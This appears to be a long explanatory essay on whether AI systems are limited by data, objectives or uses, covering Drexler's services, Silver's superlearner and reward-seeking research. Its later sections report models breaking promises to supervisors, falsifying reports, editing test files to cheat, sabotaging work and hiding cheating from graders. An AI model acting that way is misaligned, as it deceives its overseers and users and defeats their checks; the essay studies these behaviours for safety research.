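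A lack of ideas causes some delays that appear to come from a lack of data. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it as a general tool for editing genes. He thinks hundreds of discoveries like this have yet to be made because no one has seen the connection.

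A capable system might also find substitutes, such as a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals. Better drugs would shorten trials too. Many clinical trials are large because the drug has only a small effect, which takes many patients to detect. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

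Persuasion could remove human obstacles, but it can't change how cells behave. Equally persuasive arguments might lead a regulator to drop a pointless form or a necessary safety trial, and the system's objective would influence which of these it argued for dropping.

Amodei expects such workarounds to accumulate, so that other factors limit intelligence severely at first but less over time. Others think he still overstates the limits. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and will become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will be irrelevant.

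The commenter is right that failing to think of a workaround doesn't prove there isn't one. But even if one exists, we don't know how long it will take to build, and a new laboratory method needs trials before anyone can rely on it. The AI Futures Project's prediction is mostly about how capable the systems will become. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods would affect the world slowly, because people and organisations still have to adopt the results.

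### Mathematics, driving and medicine

If the price and speed of trials matter as much as these arguments suggest, AI should advance fastest where it can test ideas on a computer. Mathematics is the clearest case. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that checking a proof in ordinary language takes a lot of work, whereas a program can check a proof written in Lean, a language for expressing mathematics precisely.

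In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, each with a version in Lean. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9%), according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results took an average of about three hours of computing by the standard of ChatGPT Pro, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports.

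Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours after posting them. A drug company that chose the wrong compound might not find out until the end of a trial. But the problems are still difficult without physical delays. The model didn't have to wait for experiments with cells or colliders, yet more than nine-tenths of the problems produced no published result.

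Chollet's claim that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920 is a poor guide to what followed. Even Yudkowsky broadly agreed with it as a description of recent history, though he blamed human bureaucracy and didn't expect a single AI to be as slow. Kelly wrote in 2017 that AI systems were not becoming twice as smart even every ten years. No single score can measure that, but AI systems went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to scoring almost perfectly on it within six months. Chollet and Kelly were more convincing about experiments in the physical world than about how quickly AI would improve.

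Narayanan and Kapoor's position fits the results in mathematics better, because they allow for sudden improvements in AI methods but predict delays in putting them to use. Driverless cars are one of their main examples. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its competitor Waymo and had a worse safety record. Cruise lost its licence, which they consider a big part of why it fell behind. A system that learned faster might have needed fewer miles of practice, but Cruise would still have needed a licence to drive them.

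In medicine, they describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The test records contained this information, but a warning is useful only before the doctor has made the diagnosis.

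More learning capacity wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a better learner might have relied on the antibiotics even more. Someone could have found the mistake without a hospital trial by asking what a doctor would know at the time of the warning. The delay in finding it came partly from slow testing on real patients and partly from an objective that rewarded accuracy on old records.

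## General learners built to be put to any use, from 2019

Epic's sepsis tool had a badly chosen objective, but it could only raise an alarm or fail to raise one. The worst it could do was miss a warning, which is bad for patients, and a hospital could stop using it. The best case for the capacity claim starts from tools like this. If people build very capable systems to do one limited job at a time, the jobs they choose will limit what happens, even when an objective is imperfect. In 2019 Drexler developed this idea into an alternative to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single agent with a goal.

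### Drexler's services

Drexler calls his model comprehensive AI services. A service performs a task for somebody, such as translating a document or designing a bridge. Together, the services could eventually cover every task people want done, at a superintelligent level. One of those tasks is developing new services, which makes the arrangement general. Drexler's general intelligence is more like an industry that can make a system for any purpose than a mind that can learn any skill.

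Suppose a hospital wants software that finds fractures in X-rays.

1. The hospital describes the task to a development service.
2. The development service collects X-rays, trains several candidate systems and tests them, while people check the results.
3. It delivers the best candidate, which finds fractures and does nothing else.
4. If the hospital later wants to find tumours too, it asks the development service for another product.

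Drexler's distinction between learning and competence can be used to divide the work between a system that learns and a system that acts. The development service has the capacity to learn but never makes decisions about patients. The fracture-finder that affects them no longer learns.

He applies the same idea to AI research. Research consists of many tasks, such as proposing a design or testing it, and specialised tools can do each of them. As the tools improve, they speed up the development of better tools. In this way, progress could become extremely fast without any system rewriting itself, and people could guide and monitor the work without approving every step.

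A system can have broad knowledge and still do only a bounded task. Drexler's main example is translation. A good translator has to know a lot about the world, since documents can be about anything, but a translation service can use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can make a system safer. If developers optimise a translator hard for accuracy, speed and low cost, they leave little room in it for abilities that don't help with translation.

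### Small tasks and the orthogonality thesis

Drexler draws a more hopeful conclusion from the orthogonality thesis than people usually do when they cite it as a warning that a brilliant system could have a terrible goal. If any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal, it can also serve a small one, such as translating a particular contract by noon. He argues that the thesis weakens Bostrom's argument about shared intermediate goals, because not every goal gives a system a reason to gather resources or protect itself. A set of systems with limited goals could still provide every service people want.

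Drexler accepts that something like self-preservation could appear without anyone intending it. He compares it to a tropism, such as a plant's tendency to grow towards light. Customers keep the services they like and drop the others, so the remaining services may come to have features that help them survive. A popular app spreads to more phones without a plan to spread. People may also ask for such behaviour directly, for example by ordering a service that protects a computer network from attack.

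This is a fair use of the thesis as a claim about what is possible. It shows that high intelligence is compatible with a modest goal, but not that developers will choose modest goals or that training will reliably produce them. A system given a small task also needs a limit on its effort, as Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips showed.

Drexler warns that even under this model, powerful services could help bad actors, produce addictive applications and make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. The first two dangers come from how people use the services, as one would expect from the capacity claim. The third also comes from use, but the objective matters again because the customer has ordered a system with goals of its own.

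### Whether people want limited tools

An obvious reply is that customers don't want to manage hundreds of services. A company owner who wants higher profits would rather tell one system to raise them than order a market forecast, an advertisement and a delivery schedule separately. A competitor who delegates everything may also move faster.

Drexler answers that an all-purpose agent has no compelling advantage, because people would value it only for the services it performs. He also distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. A factory may need software to respond to a fault within a second, but its owners can take a week to decide whether to build another factory. AI systems can propose options with their costs and risks, and the owners can choose, so competition gives owners little reason to hand over the most important decisions.

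Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, agrees that people could get the benefits of superintelligence safely without building superintelligent agents. Companies say they want something more ambitious. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the leading developers aim for AI general enough to do anything a human can do. A sufficiently large collection of services, as in Drexler's model, would also meet that aim, but most developers have pursued it with general models.

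The agents people use in 2026 partly fit his predictions. A programmer can tell a coding agent to fix a bug and leave it to read the files, edit them and run the tests. The task has a definite end, and the model's developer usually keeps its parameters fixed while customers use it. But the same model can also plan a holiday or draft a contract. Developers train one general model and rely on instructions and permissions to limit it to a task, and customers can change these quickly.

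Many current uses are bounded, as Drexler expected, but the systems behind them are not. A user can ask a general model for something with no natural end, such as the highest possible profit for as long as the company exists. A system built only to find fractures would be useless for that. In Drexler's model, both the product and the request limit what a system does, and general agents lack much of the protection that the product provided.

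### Sutskever's student

Sutskever wants a more general learner than today's models. In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, where he described the superintelligent 15-year-old, he said that current models generalise much worse than people do. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second.

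Sutskever suspected that the choice of training tasks was partly responsible. Companies have teams that create tasks for reinforcement learning, and these teams may take ideas from public tests because they want good scores on release day. He compared the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He and Patel agreed that a student who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well would probably have the better career.

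If this is right, a narrow objective can limit learning capacity. Developers who train a system to score well on certain tests get one that is worse at everything else than they would expect from its scores. Anyone who wants a system that can be put to any use therefore has to choose its training objectives especially carefully.

Sutskever's explanation of how people learn so well raises a further difficulty for the capacity claim. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without a teacher who scores every turn, because they can already sense how well they are driving. Sutskever compares this sense to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much reward a situation will lead to. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game.

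He thinks emotions may serve some of this function in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

This suggests that a fast learner may need to bring some values to each new job. A real 15-year-old who starts training as a doctor already dislikes failure and wants other people's respect, and both help with the training. But one patient is weak evidence about software. Sutskever also said that a system could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, but he hopes to build a fast learner.

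Sutskever also wants the student to arrive with values. He told Patel that companies should aspire to build AI that cares about sentient life, which he thinks may be easier than building AI that cares only about human life, because the AI will itself be sentient. He speculated that people feel empathy because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this goal might not leave humans in control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion but thought companies should consider it.

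The goal of caring about sentient life would limit what people could do with the system. If it had that goal, it would refuse to help a user torture someone, however well it could learn the necessary skills. Sutskever's plan is therefore a poor example of a general learner limited only by how people use it.

He also said that it would help to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, although he didn't know how. A cap would protect people from bad users as well as bad goals. But his warning about a system that pursues even a sensible aim too single-mindedly concerns the objective and how the system pursues it. One answer he considered was not to build "an RL [reinforcement learning] agent in the usual sense". People pursue a reward, tire of it and pursue another, and he pointed out that governments contain branches that constantly oppose one another.

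Later in the interview, Sutskever moved closer to Drexler's view, suggesting that a superintelligence could be narrow and still useful. Competition might lead one company to specialise in litigation and another in some other complicated business. Patel asked why one company couldn't have copies of its learner master every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but expected accumulated experience to matter, because rivals might not want to repeat the huge amount of computation that gave one company its lead in litigation.

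Patel's question also matters for safety. He imagined copies that learn different jobs and then combine what they have learned, which people can't do. A single learner that merged its experience of finding fractures and of selling might pick up sales habits that Drexler's fracture-finder would never receive.

### A superlearner and its missing reward

Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by David Silver, is attempting something even closer to pure learning capacity. Silver led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind before leaving to start the company. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion.

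Silver calls the planned system a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement from the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a system that discovers all knowledge, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience. It will not be pre-trained on human text or imitate people. Huang and Lin hope it could work out the laws of physics and invent new branches of mathematics.

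But Ineffable plans to train it by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward. Silver has long treated reward as central to intelligence. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, including knowledge and learning, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. On that hypothesis, a system learns because learning helps it get more reward.

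The investors' announcements don't specify the reward. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it", but they don't say which consequences will count as good. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* quotes Silver's wish for the company to represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". This describes the company's purpose, and someone would have to turn it into a score before training a system on it.

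Silver's earlier successes didn't have this problem because the rules of Go define a win. AlphaGo Zero could play against itself and receive a clear result after every game. Physics has no final score, so the builders would have to choose what to reward, such as accurate predictions, new information or useful inventions. Knowledge-seeking agents with similar rewards behaved very differently, so the choice would matter a lot.

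Leaving out human data also makes the choice of reward more important. Language models pick up human values from text, which offers some protection, but a superlearner would have no such source. It might watch thousands of nurses comfort their patients and learn how they do it, but it would comfort a patient itself only if its reward, or something it had come to value because of that reward, gave it a reason to. Leaving out human data also removes some dangers, because the superlearner wouldn't pick up human ambition or fear of death from books.

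In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver partly answers the worry that the system might act against human interests. Ineffable will develop it in simulations, where researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. This should catch an agent that is openly cruel in the simulation. It is less informative about an agent that is kind because the simulation rewards kindness, since the outside world may not reward it.

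### Rewards from measurements and feedback

The best clue to the reward is a paper that Huang and Lin call the company's "north star". In it, Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called in April 2025 for AI systems that learn mainly from their own experience, and named the coming period the "Era of Experience". The Decoder reports that these systems would keep adapting to their environment over months or years. Sutton has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

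Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on things people can measure in the world, such as health, profits or exam results, and letting users influence which measurements count. They aim to build a general learner that has two levels of learning and that any user can direct.

1. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter.
2. A reward function turns measurements related to that goal into a single number.
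3. The agent learns to raise that number.
4. The user says how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the reward function in response.

Suppose a fitness agent measures a user's daily steps, in thousands, and hours of sleep. In a simple version, the reward is:

*R* = *a* × steps + *b* × sleep

The agent begins with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. It has found two plans, and a better learner would also find the third.

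| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward at first (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | Reward after feedback (*a* = 1, *b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage the user to walk to work | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Wake the user for walks at night | 14 | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Get the user to put the step counter on the dog | 20 | 8 | 28 | 44 |

At first the agent wakes the user at night. The exhausted user complains, and the system triples the weight on sleep. The agent then switches to encouraging walks to work, which is what the user wanted. The user's feedback has corrected a bad objective without help from the designers, which is an advantage over a fixed reward.

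The dog is a harder problem because no positive weights can make the agent prefer the honest plan. The third plan has more steps than the first and the same amount of sleep, so it gets a higher reward whenever *a* is above zero. The same is true of any formula that rises with each measurement. If *a* is zero, the two plans tie, and if *a* is negative, the agent has a reason to keep the user in bed.

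Critics of the proposal object more generally that choosing flexibly among reward functions doesn't help if every available function rewards something harmful when a very capable system maximises it. They imagine an agent that forces people to exercise forever because this improves their measured fitness. Adding a rule against visible distress would give the agent a reason to hide the distress.

The system could add the user's resting heart rate to the reward, so that the dog would no longer be enough to earn it. This works until the agent finds a way to fake the heart rate too. It also depends on the user noticing the problem. A user who sees 20,000 steps in the app and reports being delighted will teach the system that the plan is excellent.

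The objection is strongest for an agent with a lot of freedom. A coach that can send only two messages a day has few ways to cheat, and nobody has shown that every reward for such a coach would be harmful. Drexler's limits on tasks and access could therefore make Silver and Sutton's feedback more reliable. But a superlearner meant to discover all knowledge would have many more ways to act.

Some people expect developers to deal with cheating in the usual way, by noticing it and changing the reward or the training. Users don't want a program that lies about having finished its work, so companies have a commercial reason to fix this. It may even be impossible to build extremely capable systems without solving the problem, in which case it would be solved by the time systems became dangerous.

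The critics agree that this cycle of repairs works now and will probably keep working for some time, but they expect it to fail once a system can plan around it. If the fitness agent understands that the user will change the reward after discovering the dog, it has a reason to hide the dog. Repairs may also work in every situation developers test and still fail in an extreme one they didn't think of. Commercial pressure removes cheating that customers notice, so it protects less against a system that hides its cheating well.

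Developers could instead reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent with that objective would gain little from a plan to control the user's life, just as BoMAI gained nothing from power outside its room. But it also would not make the plans lasting months or years that Silver and Sutton see as a major benefit of learning from experience.

Drexler in 2019, and Turner later, also replied that the agent may not aim at its reward at all. Many people avoid an addictive drug that they know would feel extremely good, because they judge taking it by the values they have now. An agent might likewise come to value its users' health and refuse to tamper with the step counter.

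This is possible, but it leaves designers with less control over the goal. Training might also produce an agent that values high step counts for their own sake. If its user then tried to change the reward to favour rest, it could resist the change for the same reason people refuse the drug. The critics object that nobody has yet written down a reward that would make a superintelligent learner kind as well as capable. They accept that the problem may be solvable, since some combination of drives and experience evidently makes some people both very capable and kind.

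### A use is an objective that arrives later

The fitness user and the hospital that orders a system to find fractures both supply a goal long after the designers have finished their work. A use has to include a standard of success, or the system has no way to measure whether it is doing the job. A use is therefore an objective that is supplied later, usually by someone other than the designers.

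The claim that a general learner is limited only by its uses therefore means that its users' objectives determine what it does, which is a version of the objective claim. The remaining disagreement is about whose objective the system follows. This matters in practice because designers can spend months testing one objective before release, but no one can test them all when millions of users may each supply several a day, often in a careless sentence.

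The system also needs some reason to take up a user's objective. A real student who is told to become a doctor may decide to go to sea instead. Developers have to train the system to follow instructions, and if they succeed, following instructions is itself a learned goal. This goal is much more flexible than making paperclips, but it can still go wrong. If an assistant has learned to maximise the share of requests it fulfils, and it has a 60% chance of completing a difficult request but a 95% chance of completing an easier one, it will try to persuade the user to ask for the easier one.

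A learner would carry no goals from one use to the next only if each new instruction completely replaced the previous aim. A small remnant of the old aim could be hard to detect. Suppose developers train a system to sell medicines and then use it to advise doctors. It now scores its advice mainly by the benefit to the patient, but it still adds one-tenth of a point for each unit sold.

| Treatment | Benefit to patient | Sales | Benefit + 0.1 × sales |
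|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Y | 7.8 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Z | 5 | 40 | 9 |

If the system knows only X and Y, it recommends Y, and the patient loses 0.2 points of benefit, which a doctor might never notice. The old aim changes the choice between two treatments only when they differ in benefit by less than one-tenth of their difference in sales, so a test in which one treatment is clearly better and sales are similar would not reveal the problem.

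A better learner might also discover Z. It would recommend Z for the same reason, and the patient would lose 3 points. The leftover aim is no stronger than before, but the system has found a much more effective way to serve it. The learner could instead discover a treatment with a benefit of 12, in which case the patient would gain. The effect of greater capacity depends on whether the best new options for the old aim are also good for the new one.

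Besides having its aim replaced, the learner must have no interest in what its next use will be, or it may try to influence the choice or avoid being reassigned. Any values that help it learn quickly must also not favour particular results in the jobs it learns. A general dislike of errors might meet this condition, but a desire for approval might not, because a doctor who wants patients' approval may tell them what they want to hear.

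A system that keeps learning can start without leftover aims and still acquire one in its first job. If copies combine their experience, the aim can spread to copies that never did that job. Drexler's arrangement avoids much of this problem by making a separate product for each task and stopping its learning before release. But the product then can't improve while it works, which is what Sutskever and Silver want their learners to do.

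Researchers could test for leftover goals by training one copy in sales and then medicine, and another in medicine alone, until both knew the same amount about treating patients. If the two copies then recommended different treatments, that would suggest that something other than medical skill had carried over. The test would need to include treatments like Z, which have unusually high sales and a modest benefit, because a weak preference for sales might not affect recommendations in ordinary cases.

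## What trained systems do with the objective they are given, from 2022

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) reported a real system that pursued something other than its specified objective. They trained an agent to play a video game in which it ran through a level and was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the right.

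The specified objective correctly rewarded collecting the coin, but in the training levels an agent could score just as well by always running right. Over 100 levels, an agent that looks for the coin and an agent that runs right would each collect 100 coins. If the designers had moved the coin in 5 of those levels, the agent that runs right might have collected only 95, and training could then have favored looking for the coin.

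In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skill in new surroundings but uses it to pursue a learned goal that differs from the specified objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar mistake outside games. A program meant to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

A better learner might not have avoided the mistake with the coin, because nothing in the training levels could reveal it. A learner that already knew about video games might have guessed that coins matter more than walls, but that guess would have come from its prior knowledge.

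### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner's theorems about power had treated reward as the agent's goal. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that this is a misleading way to think about training. On his account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, whether or not the agent knows that rewards exist.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a passage that uses Turner's example of a robot that picks up rubbish. The robot might learn a rule such as "if something that looks like rubbish is near the centre of view, run this grabbing routine". Each reward strengthens the rule, and afterwards the robot grabs rubbish because it sees rubbish. If somebody installed a button that gave the maximum reward whenever it was pressed, this rule would give the robot no reason to press it. But if the robot pressed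 the button by accident during training, training would strengthen whatever had led to the press.

Turner's argument explains the coin agent well. The coin caused the reward, and the reward strengthened the agent's tendency to run to the right, so it ended up doing that. Turner denies only that training on a reward automatically produces an agent that aims at reward, so the argument still allows for such an agent.

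*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to predict which motivations training will produce, based on how well each candidate does under training and how likely the system was to have it in the first place. One example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. A desire to solve the user's problem, to pass tests, or to get reward for its own sake could each do well under that training.

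When several motivations earn the same reward, other features of training determine which one the system learns. One is the set of tendencies the model has before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to study how these tendencies affect the result, including cases where those that start out stronger are reinforced more. Another is the route that training takes. *Models don't get reward* warns against picturing training as a free choice among all the parameter settings that score well. Training moves in small steps, so it favours a good setting surrounded by other fairly good ones over an isolated setting that scores slightly better.

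### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Whether language models aim at reward has become a practical question, because they have far more information about their own training than the coin agent had. A language model can reason that its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, will probably run certain tests. A model is reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them.

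People often confuse this with reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) explains that a system can do either without the other.

| | Reasons about what will earn reward | Doesn't think about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does something unintended that scores well | A coding model expects that faking its test results will score well, and fakes them | A boat in a video game goes round in circles to collect points |
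| Behaves as intended | A coding model could fake its results but expects a grader to notice | A coding model solves the problem it was given |

A tester who looked only at results would see no difference between the two well-behaved coding models. Their behavior would differ if the first one classified a task as unmonitored.

This makes reward-seeking harder to train away than a habit of running to the right. The usual remedy for a bad proxy is to add training examples where it fails, such as levels with the coin on the left. A competent reward-seeker would work out what the grader rewards in the new examples too, and score as well as a model trying to do what its developers intended.

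### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They change what a model believes about its grader and measure how much its behaviour changes.

Telling the model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, a model thought a stated grader preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. The researchers therefore trained the new beliefs into the model.

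1. They write two opposite descriptions of the world. In one, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
2. A language model turns each description into thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. There are about 4,600 for each party's preference.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set of documents.
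4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each copy uses double quotation marks.

The documents describe what each party prefers and never how AI models respond, since a model might just imitate the behaviour it had read about. The result is a gap between the two copies:

gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, other party wants the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, other party wants *f*)

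Here *f* is a feature such as double quotation marks, and *R* is the share of programs that have it. Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, so the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

An earlier version of the method failed because it changed only one party's preference. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favoured a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law, so it adopted the style. Giving two parties directly conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

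Percentages can also understate a change in a model that already has a strong habit. A rise from 90% to 99% is 9 points, but it raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore measure the gap in log-odds, where equal steps multiply the odds by the same factor.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. One version learned to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, its results pointed slightly towards the grader for the version meant to please users. They attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. This seems plausible, but it means that the absolute size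 of a gap is less reliable than a change in it.

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to increase the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of programming style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and European law. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose as the run went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever they had read.

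The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The researchers don't know why.

### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could complete only by using the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

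| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing about doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

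The late checkpoint followed the grader rather than the leadership in both conditions. It kept its promise 91% of the time when the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished no matter what, so its honesty looks like another way of satisfying the grader. In one example, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, but reasoned that the grader runs tests and would fail an unfinished task, so it made the promise and then broke it.

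The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so that rate doesn't show that the documents made it dishonest. Its behaviour changed only when it read that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they all discuss honesty and so made it more salient.

In a second test, the model had to choose between falsifying reports to a regulator and accepting bad consequences. The late checkpoint's choice again depended much more on what it believed about the grader.

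These results don't fit the simple form of either side of the dispute about superintelligence. Two copies with the same history of rewards did opposite things because their beliefs about the objective differed, so the specified objective did not fully determine their behavior. To predict what the late checkpoint would do, a developer would need to know what the grader rewards, the model's beliefs about what it rewards, and how strongly those beliefs affect the model's behavior. The original version of AIXI was similar, since it had to learn from experience which owner's rewards it was working for.

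The results are equally hard to reconcile with the claim that how people use a system determines what it does. The model had made a promise at the supervisor's request, but the late checkpoint usually kept it only when it thought the grader wanted it to. Training had left the model aiming for a high score, and its users' instructions didn't replace that aim.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of learning capacity from that of the amount of reward, because both grew during the run. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might learn the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and found that neither explanation could account for the results.

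### How far the result extends

All the evidence about change over time comes from one training run of one model. Most of the tasks were short, and the method covers only the parties the researchers thought to include. Training on the documents might also have altered the models in ways nobody checked.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the first attempt to repeat the experiment on another model, did not reproduce the growth in reward-seeking. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

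This is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always have the effect seen in o3. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Olmo may not seek reward, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to reveal that it does. Testing a version of Olmo trained to please its grader would help distinguish these explanations. If the method couldn't detect reward-seeking in that version, it could hardly rule it out in the original.

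Other signs of reward-seeking don't depend on invented documents. Højmark and colleagues describe a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for an odd number. Data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to ignore the user. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of cases and acted to please them in 39% to 42%. These rates hardly differ between checkpoints, but Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning about graders became more common over the same run.

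A model may also represent its grader internally without mentioning it in its output. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which monitoring of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In tests of Claude Fable 5, researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using the representation.

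### How cheating spreads

If training can teach a model to care about its grader, we would expect training that rewards cheating to do so faster. Højmark and colleagues tested this on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. The grader accepted any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to pass by changing the test files.

The researchers measured how strongly each model's programming style followed the grader's supposed preference. They averaged the gap over conflicts with users, leadership and European law.

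| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The style was a compact way of writing lists, which has nothing to do with changing test files, so the models had learned something broader than that one trick. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking more readily than Kimi, which agrees with the measurements.

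In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing a test. For example, it cooperated with malicious people and attempted to sabotage work.

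The same researchers found that they could prevent much of this by wording the training prompts to present cheating as acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the habit no longer spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Similarly, bluffing at poker needn't make someone a liar at home, because the rules of the game allow it.

Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that the new prompt reduces the conflict between what the developers seem to want and what the grader rewards, so the model doesn't learn to put the grader first. They call the protection partial. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that such measures can hide the bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it.

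*Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests extending the idea by marking the part of training that teaches skills. Earlier training could teach the model that an assistant sometimes has to pursue reward in that part, and that doing so isn't part of the assistant's general character. The proposal is speculative for now and would work only if the model kept treating the marked part as a special case.

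The inoculation prompting results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the specified objective determines what a system becomes. The model was scored by the same rule under both wordings of the prompt and cheated under both, but the wording changed how it learned to behave in other situations. The designers still determined the outcome, through the prompts as well as the reward.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

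The simplest defence against goal misgeneralisation is more varied training, as with the coin. Developers also use variety to try to make a system learn well in general. But it may encourage reward-seeking, because the grader is one of the few things that very different tasks have in common.

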